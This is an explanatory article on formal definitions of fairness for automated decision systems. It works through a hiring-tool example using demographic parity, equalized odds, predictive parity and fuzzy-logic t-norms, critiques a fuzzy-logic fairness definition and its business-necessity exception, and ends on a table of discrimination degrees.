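# Formal definitions of fairness for AI decision systems: logic, graded predicates and context

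## Fairness, predicates and degrees of truth: the background

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether software that makes or informs decisions about people treats them fairly. Banks use such software to decide who gets a loan, courts use it to estimate who will reoffend, and employers use it to choose which applicants to interview. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed many definitions of fairness for these systems, and a large share are formulas that an auditor can calculate from a table of past decisions.

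The definitions often conflict, partly because the ordinary words behind them are ambiguous. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Introduction to the principle of fairness*, "fairness" has dozens of interpretations in current English, from equity to consistency to honesty, although its ethical and legal uses converge on equality and non-discrimination. "Bias" is also broad. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, defines it as covering "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes". A system can be inaccurate without being unjust, and its outcomes can differ between groups without anyone being prejudiced, so reporting "bias" in this sense does not identify which fault the system has.

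Logicians define words like these by writing a formula built from named parts and stating separately what each part refers to in the case at hand.

### A hiring tool

Suppose a company uses a tool to shortlist job applicants, and the tool shortlists 60% of the men and 45% of the women. We can't tell from these percentages alone whether the tool is fair, because several other questions are unanswered.

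Someone has to choose the group, and the obvious choice, women as a whole, can hide differences among women. An overall rate of 45% could be made up of 60% for younger women and 30% for an equal number of older women, who would then have most of the complaint. Auditors usually compare groups such as races and genders because, as the textbook Fairness and Machine Learning points out in *Relative notions of fairness*, many societies have been organized around both, so the same people may meet obstacles in education, credit and housing as well as in employment.

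Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure, such as a place on the shortlist or a job offer, and the gap may shrink or grow from one stage to the next. An auditor can then subtract one rate from the other, divide one by the other, or compare only the qualified applicants. Finally, the auditor needs to know how large a gap matters. With 20 applicants of each sex, the percentages amount to 12 men and 9 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 20,000 of each, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but whether a real gap of that size is acceptable would still be an open question.

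### Formulas and interpretations

Model theory is the branch of logic that studies how sentences get their meaning. Some sentences express nothing true or false because information about their words is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* calls this missing information an "interpretation". Its example is "He is killing all of them", which becomes true or false once a reader learns that "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" are the pigeons in his loft.

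A fairness definition works the same way. Take the sentence "no group member is disadvantaged for being a member". In logical notation it becomes:

∀x (S(x) → ¬D(x))

The formula means that for every x, if x is a group member, then x is not disadvantaged for being one. S and D are predicates, or names for properties. The formula does not define these properties or specify whom "every x" ranges over.

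On one interpretation, x ranges over last year's applicants, S(x) means that x ticked "female" on the form, and D(x) means that the tool rejected x but would have shortlisted the same application with "male" ticked. An auditor can test D(x) by changing the ticked box and running the tool again. If the tool never reads the box, D is false of everyone and the sentence is true, despite the 60% and the 45%.

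Now let D(x) mean that the tool rejected x and that x belongs to the group with the lower selection rate. All the rejected women, 55% of those who applied, satisfy D, so the sentence is false, even though the formula and the data are the same as before. A critic may object that this reading drops the word "for", since it no longer requires that sex caused the rejection. That may be a good objection, but it concerns the choice of interpretation, which the formula does not settle.

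The range of x matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Lambrecht and Tucker's study of an advertisement for careers in science and engineering that its designers meant to be gender-neutral. More men than women saw it, which the researchers attributed to other advertisers outbidding it for women's attention. If x ranges only over applicants, an audit would miss people who never learned of the job.

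Even the interpretation of S is disputed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a tool that has no data on sex but has learned that a mathematics degree predicts success as a programmer. If a society steers men into mathematics and women away from it, they argue, then being likely to study mathematics is part of what it is to be a man there, so the tool does use information about sex. On this view, the test with the tick-box checks only the recorded label, not the group itself. Weinberger replies that causal tests still work if they focus on the signals of sex or race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong and a modest version of the criticism. The strong version holds that parity between labelled groups has no meaning for real fairness. The modest version, which is hard to reject, requires researchers and policy makers to publish and defend their interpretation of S, meaning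 the understanding of sex or race that their results depend on.

### The common measures

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, here 0.60 for men and 0.45 for women. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), the most widely adopted criterion of fairness between groups requires predictions to be statistically independent of group membership. This criterion is usually applied as demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates.

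Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so auditors relax the requirement. The paper *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets two relaxed versions side by side. One takes the absolute difference between the rates and requires that it stay within a tolerance ε. The other takes the ratio of the rates and requires that it reach at least 0.8, a figure with its origin in United States hiring rules. For the hiring tool:

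- difference: 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15
- ratio (the impact ratio): 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The tool fails the ratio test. It passes the difference test if ε is 0.2 and fails it if ε is 0.1.

The difference and the ratio can also change independently. Suppose the company becomes more selective and the tool shortlists 6% of men and 4.5% of women. The ratio is still 0.75, but the difference falls to 0.015. If the auditor instead counts rejections in the original case, 40% of men and 55% of women, the difference is still 0.15, but the smaller rate divided by the larger is about 0.73.

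Neither measure takes any account of who was qualified. Error-rate comparisons do. Equalized odds requires that qualified men and qualified women have the same chance of a place on the shortlist, and that unqualified men and unqualified women do too. Equal opportunity is a looser criterion that applies only to the qualified. The following invented figures fit the running example:

| | Men | Women |
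|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 54 | 36 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 6 | 9 |
| All shortlisted | 60 | 45 |

The tool shortlists 90% of qualified applicants of either sex (54 of 60 men and 36 of 40 women) and 15% of unqualified applicants of either sex (6 of 40 men and 9 of 60 women). It satisfies equalized odds, although the selection rates for men and women differ by 15 points. But if 50 men and 50 women count as qualified, and the tool shortlists 48 of those men and 40 of those women, the rates for qualified applicants are 96% and 80%. Equalized odds then fails, even if the tool still shortlists 60 men and 45 women in total. Whether the tool satisfies equalized odds therefore depends on the predicate "qualified", and the records used to decide who is qualified may be managers' past judgments, including any prejudice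 in them.

A further criterion, predictive parity, requires that shortlisted candidates be equally likely to be qualified in both groups. The figures in the table don't meet it, because 90% of the shortlisted men are qualified (54 of 60) but only 80% of the shortlisted women are (36 of 45).

The best-known controversy in the field concerns COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news site ProPublica examined it in 2016. Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which suggested that the tool was fair. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high-risk far more often than white people. Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, then proved that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds when the groups differ in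 their base rates, meaning the share of each group that actually reoffends, repays or is qualified.

Evening out the base rates in the data can hide a disparity from an auditor. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The tool then appeared to reach parity on the traditional measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ in a detail such as the name.

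All these measures compare groups. Individual fairness compares people: similar applicants should receive similar predictions. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give the usual mathematical form, in which the distance between two people's predictions may be at most a constant L times the distance between the people themselves:

d_P(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ≤ L · d_F(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here x stands for a person's relevant features and ŷ for the tool's prediction. The difficulty lies in defining d_F, the measure of how alike two applicants are. An employer who treats a two-year career break as a difference between two otherwise identical applicants may build an old disadvantage into the measure. Individual fairness can also conflict with demographic parity. If the company equalizes selection rates by giving women a lower cut-off score, a man and a woman with the same score between the two cut-offs receive different decisions.

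### Vagueness, ambiguity and context dependence

It can be unclear for several reasons whether a term such as "disadvantaged" or "group member" applies to someone. People often call all of these cases "vague", but philosophers of language distinguish them because they need different solutions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a widely accepted account on which a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Suppose the tool shortlists a woman but ranks her a few places lower than it would have ranked a man, so the interviewers see her on the second morning. She is a borderline case of "disadvantaged". Some borderline cases disappear with better information, and this one might if the company knew that candidates seen on the second morning are never hired. Others would remain even if every fact were known. "Group member" is also vague, because no particular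 birthday turns an employee into an older worker.

An expression is ambiguous when it has several meanings. "Disadvantaged" can mean "from a poor background" or "treated worse than others in this decision", and a rich woman whom the tool rejects because of her sex is disadvantaged only in the second sense. The two senses can be confused even if each is precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) warns against mistaking generality for ambiguity. "Aunt" covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, yet it has one meaning. Similarly, "group member" covers women who applied online and women who applied by post without being ambiguous.

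A context-dependent term has a stable meaning that picks out different things in different settings. The standard example, used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity*, is "I am hungry", whose content changes with the speaker. In a fairness policy that a company applies at several sites, "group member" is context-dependent if "the group" means whichever sex is in the minority at each site, such as women at an engineering firm or perhaps men at a nursing school. "Disadvantaged" shifts with the decision that follows. A tool that wrongly flags people as high-risk disadvantages them if the flag leads to jail, but arguably not if it leads to helpful services. The predicate then applies in one deployment and not in the other. A strict linguist might attribute this to a change in the facts rather than in the word's meaning, but the effect is much the same for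 someone checking a formula.

Policy writers can remove ambiguity by stating the intended meaning, and context dependence by naming the deployment. Vagueness is harder to remove. Defining "child" as anyone under eighteen replaces the ordinary word with a more precise one; it does not reveal where childhood ends, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its entry on vagueness. Such replacements are neither true nor false, and people judge them by their simplicity, their usefulness and how well they fit the clear cases. A threshold of 0.8 on the impact ratio is a replacement of this kind. It makes "too large a gap" checkable, but it treats 0.79 and 0.81 as opposites.

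### Degrees of truth

Another response to vagueness is to leave the boundary blurred and measure the degree to which a term applies. In 1965, Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, to which a thing can belong to a degree between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic similarly gives statements degrees of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains that 0 means totally false, 1 means totally true, and the numbers between mean partly true.

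The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* compares two ways to model the word "tall". With a fixed threshold at 180 cm, the graph of "tall" is a step from false to true. With a variable threshold, "tall" becomes a graded predicate and its graph is a smooth S-shaped curve. In the entry's example, a man of 175 cm is tall to degree 0.16, a man of 180 cm to degree 0.5, and a man of 185 cm to degree 0.84.

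Formulas need little change to include graded predicates. In classical logic, an interpretation assigns each predicate a yes or a no for each person, and in fuzzy logic it assigns a number. For example, a company might decide that "older worker" is true to degree 0 at age 35, 0.5 at 45 and 1 at 55. A statement about "every x" has the lowest degree of truth among all the individuals (strictly, the greatest lower bound), so "every applicant was treated well" is only as true as "this applicant was treated well" is for the applicant who fared worst.

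Hájek, Godo and Esteva (1995), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, insist that truth degrees are not probabilities, though people easily confuse the two. A probability expresses how strongly someone should believe a statement that is simply true or false, whereas a truth degree expresses how true a statement is when it can be more or less true. Suppose an applicant left the age box blank. The company may think it 50% probable that this person is over 55, and the birth certificate would change that 0.5 to 0 or 1. If the company knows the applicant is 45, it may hold that "this is an older worker" is true to degree 0.5, which the birth certificate would not change.

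Truth degrees and probabilities also differ formally. The truth degree of "A and B" depends only on the degrees of A and of B, while the probability of "A and B" also depends on how A and B are related. In one toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability 0.5, and the probability of both together is 0. Heads and "not tails" also each have probability 0.5, but the probability of both together is 0.5. So no function of the two individual probabilities can give the probability of "A and B" in every case.

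Hájek and colleagues show how to combine fuzzy logic and probability consistently. They treat "rain is probable" as a vague statement, whose truth degree a logician may set equal to the probability of rain. In the same way, an auditor can use a selection rate or a gap between rates, both of which come from counting, as the truth degree of a statement such as "women do well out of this tool". Truth degrees can also come from opinion. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024), which defines fairness between groups in fuzzy logic, proposes questionnaires as one source.

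Some philosophers think fuzzy logic misdescribes vagueness. Drawing one sharp line between tall and not tall seemed artificial, but fuzzy logic draws infinitely many, such as the line between statements true to degree 0.32 and statements any truer than that. Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A defender can answer that polygons with more and more sides come closer and closer to a circle, though no straight side is curved. Rival accounts include epistemicism, which holds that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can know, and supervaluationism, which holds that a borderline statement has no truth value. The dispute matters less for auditing a hiring tool than it may seem, because the auditor can use a workable model without settling what vagueness is. But Sainsbury's objection still applies to anyone who reports that a person belongs to a group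 to degree 0.62 and cannot explain why the figure isn't 0.6.

### Three logics and their arithmetic

Calculating with truth degrees requires rules for "and" and for "if … then". The rule for "and" is a t-norm, a function that takes the degrees x and y of two statements and returns the degree of their conjunction. The order and grouping of the statements do not affect the result, raising x or y never lowers it, and combining x with a fully true statement leaves x unchanged. Basic Logic (BL), which Petr Hájek developed in the 1990s, is the logic of all continuous t-norms. Every continuous t-norm is built from those of Łukasiewicz, Product and Gödel logic.

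Each t-norm determines its own rule for "if A then B", called the residuum. Its value is the largest degree z for which "A and z" is no higher than B. The implication is fully true in all three logics if B is at least as true as A, but the logics differ if B is less true. In the table, A is "men do well out of this tool", with degree 0.60, and B is "women do well out of this tool", with degree 0.45.

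| Logic | "A and B" (t-norm) | With 0.60 and 0.45 | "If A then B" (residuum, for x > y) | With 0.60 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | 0.05 | 1 − x + y | 0.85 |
| Product | x · y | 0.27 | y / x | 0.75 |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | 0.45 | y | 0.45 |

A table in Krasanakis and Papadopoulos's paper misprints the Łukasiewicz t-norm with "min" in place of "max". The misprinted version would make the conjunction of 0.3 and 0.4 equal to −0.3, which is not a truth degree. The paper's later calculations use the correct form.

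Two of the implications in the table give familiar comparisons of selection rates. Łukasiewicz logic gives 0.85, which is 1 minus the difference between the rates, and Product logic gives 0.75, which is their ratio. The residuum also supports chains of reasoning, because combining the degree of A with the degree of "if A then B", using the t-norm of the same logic, gives the degree of B. The result here is 0.45 in all three logics, calculated as 0.60 + 0.85 − 1 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.60 × 0.75 in Product logic, and the smaller of 0.60 and 0.45 in Gödel logic.

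Long chains of reasoning show the differences between the logics better. An argument modelled on the ancient paradox of the heap gives an example. A gap of zero is negligible. If a gap is negligible, so is a gap one tenth of a percentage point wider. After 150 such steps, the 15-point gap in the hiring example is negligible. Fuzzy logicians reply that each step is only almost true, say to degree 0.99, and that the losses add up. In Łukasiewicz logic, the 150 steps together are true to degree 0. In Product logic, they are true to degree about 0.22. In Gödel logic, where a conjunction is as true as its least true part, they are still true to degree 0.99, so the argument still supports its conclusion almost fully.

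The remaining connective, "not", has two forms. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos call them strong and weak negation, though other logicians do not always use the names this way. Strong negation defines "not A" as "A implies something totally false", so its value comes from the residuum. In Łukasiewicz logic, that value is 1 − x. In Product and Gödel logic, it is 1 if x is exactly 0, and 0 if x is higher. Weak negation is 1 − x in every logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fuzzy logic lists it among the connectives that can be added to make a system more expressive.

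Suppose the statement "the tool treats women and men differently" has degree 0.15, the difference between the selection rates. Its weak negation has degree 0.85 in all three logics. Its strong negation has degree 0.85 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0 in the other two, where the strong negation of any statement with a degree above 0 has degree 0. Strong negation is this strict so that the conjunction of a statement and its strong negation always has degree 0. With weak negation in Product logic, "the tool treats women and men differently, and it does not" would have degree 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13.

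## Group fairness defined in fuzzy logic

A logician can use rules for "and", "if … then" and "not" to define group fairness so that every part of the definition can be true to a degree. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, of the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Greece, made the fullest attempt at this in a preprint released in June 2024.

Their work is part of MAMMOth, an EU-funded project on bias in AI systems. On CORDIS, the European Commission's website for the results of such projects, *Periodic Reporting for period 1* lists the measurement of bias under fuzzy logic among the project's results. The publication list there, *Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems*, has more than thirty papers but does not include this one. No journal or conference version seems to exist.

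The follow-up work comes from the same circle of researchers. In *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) cite a second preprint by the original pair, *Interpretable and Adjustable Definitions of AI Fairness using Fuzzy Logic* (2025), as a way to let affected people decide how to compare groups and how large a gap to accept. mever-team also has a small web application, *FBL*, in which computer scientists enter abstract definitions and other people supply the truth degrees. Independent criticism of the definition is hard to find.

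### A definition in two stages

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos separate writing a definition from applying it. In the first stage, someone writes a formula in Basic Logic (BL), using predicates such as "group membership" whose meaning stays open. The formula may come from concepts that most people share, from policy makers or from regulation. In the second stage, the people concerned with a particular deployment choose one of the logics that BL covers and decide how true each predicate is. An employer and a bank could then use the same formula, with "group membership" referring to female applicants for the employer and to migrants asking for a loan for the bank.

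The two stages need different people. Specialists in fuzzy logic write the formula, social scientists collect opinions about the predicates, and computer scientists do the calculation. Few policy makers know BL, so the preprint suggests they work with a logician, much as experts in a field already help statisticians build causal models. For simple cases, the preprint offers a ready-made formula that needs only numbers.

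This arrangement makes the source of some disagreements easier to find. If two auditors use the same formula and the same logic but reach opposite verdicts on the hiring tool, they must have assigned different degrees to at least one predicate. The two stages are not completely separate, though, because the logic chosen in the second stage fixes how "and", "if … then" and strong negation work, and so determines part of what the first-stage formula means.

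### From group membership to fairness

The definition starts from two predicates, S for group membership and E for discrimination, with truth degrees s and e. The group can be any group or subgroup, or even a single person. One reading of S is that the system encounters a member of the group. Suppose half the applicants to the hiring company are women, so the company sets s at 0.5. The calculations for the hiring tool below use Product logic, which multiplies degrees for "and" and divides them for "if … then".

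The company can obtain e by asking people how much discrimination they see, or it can use an optional rule that Krasanakis and Papadopoulos provide. Let M(S) be the statement "women do well out of this tool", true to degree 0.45, and M(S′) the same statement about men, true to degree 0.60. The groups are indistinguishable to the extent that each statement implies the other. Discrimination is the weak negation of that:

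E = weak negation of (M(S) ↔ M(S′))

The implication from women to men has degree 1, because men do better. The implication from men to women has degree 0.75, the impact ratio. Together they have degree 0.75, and e is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Strong negation would not work here because in Product logic it turns 0.75 into 0, which would mean no discrimination despite the 15-point gap.

Other graded measures could also supply e. Koutsoviti-Koumeri, Napoles Ruiz and Vanhoof (2026), in *Quantifying Group Fairness with Fuzzy-Rough Sets in Pattern Classification Problems*, build one from fuzzy-rough sets, which combine graded membership with inner and outer approximations of a set. Their measure still needs a definition that connects its value to a verdict on fairness.

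In the definition of Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, three steps lead from S and E to fairness:

- Imbalance: Imb = S → Q, for some property Q. If s is above 0, Imb must itself imply E.
- Bias: Bias = S & Imb.
- Fairness: Fair = ¬Bias, using strong negation.

Imbalance means that being in the group leads to Q, and that this connection is a form of discrimination. Q might be "the tool puts a woman at a disadvantage". If the company judges Q true to degree 0.1, then imbalance has degree 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which is acceptable because it is no higher than e = 0.25.

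If the system never encounters a member of the group, s is 0 and imbalance is fully true, for the same reason that "every woman who applied was rejected" is true in classical logic when no woman applied. Such a system should not count as biased, and it doesn't, because bias requires both imbalance and group membership, so its degree is 0 when s is 0. In the hiring example, bias has degree 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

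The last step is harsh because the strong negation of 0.1 in Product logic is 0, which makes the tool fair to degree 0. Weak negation would have given 0.9, but Krasanakis and Papadopoulos want fairness and bias to exclude each other completely, and they argue that weak negation would give developers artificially easy ways to improve their score.

The drawback of this choice is that a developer who cuts bias from 0.1 to 0.001 sees no change in Fair, which stays at 0. The preprint acknowledges the problem and suggests that developers track bias, or its weak negation, while they work on a system and calculate Fair only at the end.

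### Four words for four things

This scheme distinguishes between "discrimination", "imbalance" and "bias", which the literature often treats as synonyms. Discrimination is a difference between groups, the kind auditors usually report as a "measure of bias". Imbalance links that difference to membership of a group. Bias is imbalance that occurs when the system actually encounters the group, and fairness is the absence of bias.

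The separation helps when people have to supply the numbers. A panel can rate how differently the hiring tool treats women and men without deciding whether the difference is acceptable. Someone who thinks the gap is large but justified, perhaps because a programme is correcting an earlier injustice, can give E a high degree and argue for an exception later in the chain. If a single term covered both the size of the gap and its acceptability, this person would have to understate the gap or condemn the programme.

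*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) reserves "discrimination" for the legal concept, which varies between legal systems, and describes bias as one possible cause of it. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos instead place discrimination near the start of the chain, as something an auditor measures, and bias near the end. In both papers, a statistical disparity alone does not establish a wrong. A lawyer who reads e = 0.25 as a partial finding of unlawful discrimination would misunderstand the number.

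### An upper limit on bias

The scheme does not specify the property Q, so it allows any number of definitions of bias. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos prove three theorems that put these definitions into a common form. Below, ⋆ is the t-norm of the logic in use, and f is the truth degree of an additional expression, F(S,E), which the writer of the definition chooses.

Theorem 1 concerns imbalance. Whatever definition of imbalance someone starts with, there is an F(S,E) for which the following standard form leads to the same degree of bias:

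Imb_F = S → (S & E & F(S,E))

Theorem 2 gives the degree of bias that results from the standard form:

bias = s ⋆ e ⋆ f

Theorem 3 sets the limit, which the preprint calls worst-case bias:

bias ≤ s ⋆ e

When s is above 0, the limit holds because Imb must imply E, so the degree of imbalance cannot exceed e. A t-norm never gives a lower result when one of its inputs rises, so s combined with imbalance cannot exceed s combined with e. When s is 0, both combinations are 0. (The published proof mistakenly gives bias, rather than imbalance, the value 1 in this case.) For the hiring tool, the limit is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the bias of 0.1 is below it.

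Theorem 1 depends on the continuity of the t-norms that BL covers. As f rises from 0 to 1, s ⋆ e ⋆ f rises continuously from 0 to s ⋆ e, so some value of f makes it equal the bias that the original definition gave. In the example, 0.125 × f = 0.1, so f is 0.8.

Theorem 2 uses the rule, valid throughout BL, that the degree of "A and (if A then B)" is the lower of the degrees of A and B. Here A is S, and B is the part in brackets, with degree s ⋆ e ⋆ f. Combining s with anything else cannot give more than s, so s ⋆ e ⋆ f is the lower of the two degrees and is therefore the degree of the whole formula. S occurs three times in the full formula for bias, but s enters the result only once. This is not obvious, because repeating a hypothesis can matter in fuzzy logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians add a conjunction of this type because using a partly true hypothesis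 twice may give a different degree of truth from using it once.

Theorem 1 also gives an upper bound on f, which is the degree of an expression called the worst-case generator. This expression is e ⇒ d, where ⇒ is the residuum and d is the lowest degree for which s ⋆ d ≥ s ⋆ e. In Product logic the bound is 1 if s is above 0. In other logics it may be lower, but it never reduces the maximum bias, because bias still equals s ⋆ e when f is at the bound.

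Since f can lower the result but never raise it, F(S,E) can only be used to excuse bias, through tolerances, justifications and exemptions. If nobody has proposed any, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos recommend the worst case, which is the strictest definition. A system whose worst-case bias is 0 is also unbiased under every other definition that fits the scheme.

One use of F is to ignore small gaps. In Product logic, s × e is 0 only if s or e is 0, so even the smallest gap makes Fair equal 0. To allow a tolerance, the preprint introduces a predicate Tol and sets F to the strong negation of the weak negation of "Tol implies E". Suppose Tol has degree 0.2. If e is 0.25, the implication is fully true, its weak negation is 0, and F, the strong negation of 0, is 1. The worst-case bias then stays at 0.125. If e is 0.19, the implication has degree 0.95, its weak negation is 0.05, and F, the strong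 negation of 0.05, is 0. The bias then disappears and the tool counts as fully fair.

The proof of Theorem 1 finds a suitable number f for given degrees of S and E, but it does not give a formula in ordinary predicates that produces this number in every case. The theorems leave open where F comes from, so someone must also interpret and defend it.

The limit also keeps bias scores low for small minorities if s is the group's share of applicants. Because s ⋆ e is never higher than s, a group's bias score cannot exceed the truth degree of its membership. A group that makes up 5% of applicants therefore has a score of at most 0.05, even if the tool rejects every member. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos mention another reading, in which s expresses how far society separates the group from everyone else. A small, isolated group could then have a high s, so the same formula could give it a high bias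 score.

### An exception that excuses every system

Employers sometimes defend a gap between groups by arguing that the business needs the practice that causes it. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos use this defence to illustrate how to add an exception. They introduce a predicate B, for business necessity, and stipulate that business necessity affecting group members should never imply discrimination. In symbols, they write:

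((B & S) → E) → False

This clause is the strong negation of "if there is business necessity and a group member, then there is discrimination". F(S,E) now includes it, so bias requires group membership, discrimination and this clause to all hold.

The numbers in their example are invented. A small neural network, which they trained on made-up survey answers, puts discrimination at 0.19. The group is 5% of the population, so s is 0.05. Business necessity has degree 0.10. (The text also gives it as 0.30, and it describes selection rates whose ratio is 77% and whose difference is 0%, which cannot both be exact. Neither slip affects the outcome.) They calculate in Gödel logic:

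| Step | Calculation | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| B & S | lower of 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (B & S) → E | 0.05 is below 0.19 | 1 |
| Strong negation of the line above | 1 ⇒ 0 | 0 |
| Bias | lowest of 0.05, 0.19 and 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0 ⇒ 0 | 1 |

Without the exception, bias would be 0.05 and Fair would be 0. A necessity of only 0.10 changes the system from completely unfair to completely fair, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos note that any necessity above 0 would do the same. They call the predicate potentially "highly contentious" and advise people to examine such definitions critically.

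The fault is more serious than their remark suggests, because B makes no difference. If necessity is 0, meaning the employer has no business reason, then "B & S" is totally false. An implication with a totally false condition is fully true, so its strong negation is 0. Bias is therefore 0 and Fair is 1, as before.

The same happens for every input and every t-norm. Write r for the degree of "(B & S) → E". By the definition of the residuum, r is at least e, since combining e with anything gives no more than e. It follows that

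e ⋆ ¬r ≤ r ⋆ ¬r = 0

because a statement and its strong negation always have a conjunction of degree 0. Bias contains e ⋆ ¬r as a part, so bias is always 0 and Fair is always 1.

The error does not even depend on degrees of truth. Here are the possible cases when S is true and every predicate is simply true (1) or false (0):

| B | E | (B & S) → E | Its negation | Bias | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
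| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the definition wrongly classifies the system as fair, although there is full discrimination against a group that is certainly present and no business reason for it.

In classical logic, denying "if X then E" asserts that X is true and E is false. The clause "business necessity does not imply discrimination" therefore holds only when there is no discrimination. Bias requires discrimination, so the two conditions contradict each other. The mistake is easy to make when translating from English, where the clause seems to mean only that business necessity can occur without discrimination.

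A simpler exception would use "not B" as the clause, so that bias means discrimination against group members without business necessity. This passes the test in the table because, with S and E at 1, Fair is 0 when B is 0 and 1 when B is 1. It can still fail when B is between 0 and 1. In Gödel logic the strong negation of 0.01 is 0, so a trace of business necessity would excuse any amount of discrimination. Weak negation avoids this. With necessity at 0.10, the clause has degree 0.90 and bias remains 0.05. The exception starts to reduce this bias only when necessity exceeds 0.95, and removes it only when necessity reaches 1. An employer might object that this rule is too strict, but people could sensibly argue about it.

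Anyone who writes such a definition can run these checks before collecting opinions or data. The connectives of all BL logics agree with classical logic at 0 and 1, so a table with eight rows covers every combination of S, E and B at those values. A formula that has the same truth value in all eight rows is useless as a test of fairness. Intermediate values need separate checks in the logic the deployment will use, because a formula can work at 0 and 1 but fail at values between them.

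### The case against purely probabilistic definitions

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos argue for using fuzzy logic because most fairness definitions start with probabilities, such as selection rates and error rates, but do not remain probabilistic. A researcher defines fairness as equality between two rates, then relaxes the definition to accept any difference or ratio within some threshold. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos consider both the form of comparison and the threshold usually arbitrary, and argue that the definition an auditor finally checks no longer has the properties that justified the original.

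Their main example is the 20% tolerance, which corresponds to the 0.8 threshold on the impact ratio. Researchers have reused it for false positive rates, which measure how often a system wrongly gives a positive result, and for characteristics other than sex. Nobody has explained why a figure devised for one comparison should suit the others. Statistical tests have the same problem, since the researcher must choose a significance level.

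Thresholds often lack a justification, and newer formal work has not removed the need for one. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a framework that expresses many fairness measures in a common notation, treats two quantities as similar if they agree up to a tolerance ε, which someone still has to choose.

The complaint that thresholds break logical consistency is less convincing. "The selection rates differ by no more than 0.1" is a precise statement about probabilities, and it is either true or false. It is weaker than "the selection rates are equal", but that doesn't make it inconsistent. It lacks a reason for choosing 0.1, but probability theory isn't meant to provide one. The reason might come from the consequences of wrong decisions, a statute, or an agreement among those affected. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* similarly treats the legitimacy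 of formal criteria in general as a normative question.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos partly agree. They hold that a relaxed definition may be a logical statement of a slightly different idea, and they argue that fuzzy logic can reveal that idea. Their best example uses Łukasiewicz logic, where worst-case bias is 0 as long as e is no higher than 1 − s. The permitted gap then equals the truth degree of "the system does not encounter the group". Choosing a threshold of 0.2 therefore commits the user to s = 0.8, and people can discuss whether that value is sensible for the deployment.

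Whether this makes the threshold easier to justify depends on how well people understand s. Most people could say whether a 15-point gap in shortlisting troubles them, but fewer could say whether "the system encounters a woman" is true to degree 0.8 or 0.85, although that choice changes the permitted gap from 20 points to 15. If s is the group's share of the population, as in the business-necessity example, the permitted gap for a group of 5% is 95 points, which few people would accept if someone proposed it openly.

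Fuzzy logic also needs probability to account for sample size. The hiring tool's gap gives the same e whatever the number of applicants, so e does not show whether chance could explain the gap. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest that the p-value of a statistical test, which is the probability of a gap at least as large if the groups really had equal rates, could serve as a measure of discrimination. But because a p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data, a trivial difference among millions of applicants could count as stronger discrimination than a large one among forty. An auditor who wants to know both how wide the gap is and how certain it is would do better to report two numbers.

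## One definition, three logics, different verdicts

A company that adopts the fuzzy definition of fairness still has to choose a logic and a degree of group membership. Those two choices determine whether the hiring tool that shortlists 60% of men and 45% of women counts as completely fair, almost fair or not fair at all.

### The degree of discrimination

Under the optional rule of Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, e is 1 minus the degree to which "women do well out of this tool" (0.45) and "men do well out of this tool" (0.60) imply each other. In all three logics only the implication from men to women falls short of full truth, so e is 1 minus the degree of "if men do well, women do well":

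| Logic | Calculation of e | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − (1 − 0.60 + 0.45) = 0.15 | the difference between the rates |
| Product | 1 − 0.45/0.60 = 0.25 | 1 minus the lower rate divided by the higher |
| Gödel | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 | 1 minus the lower rate, or 0 if the rates are equal |

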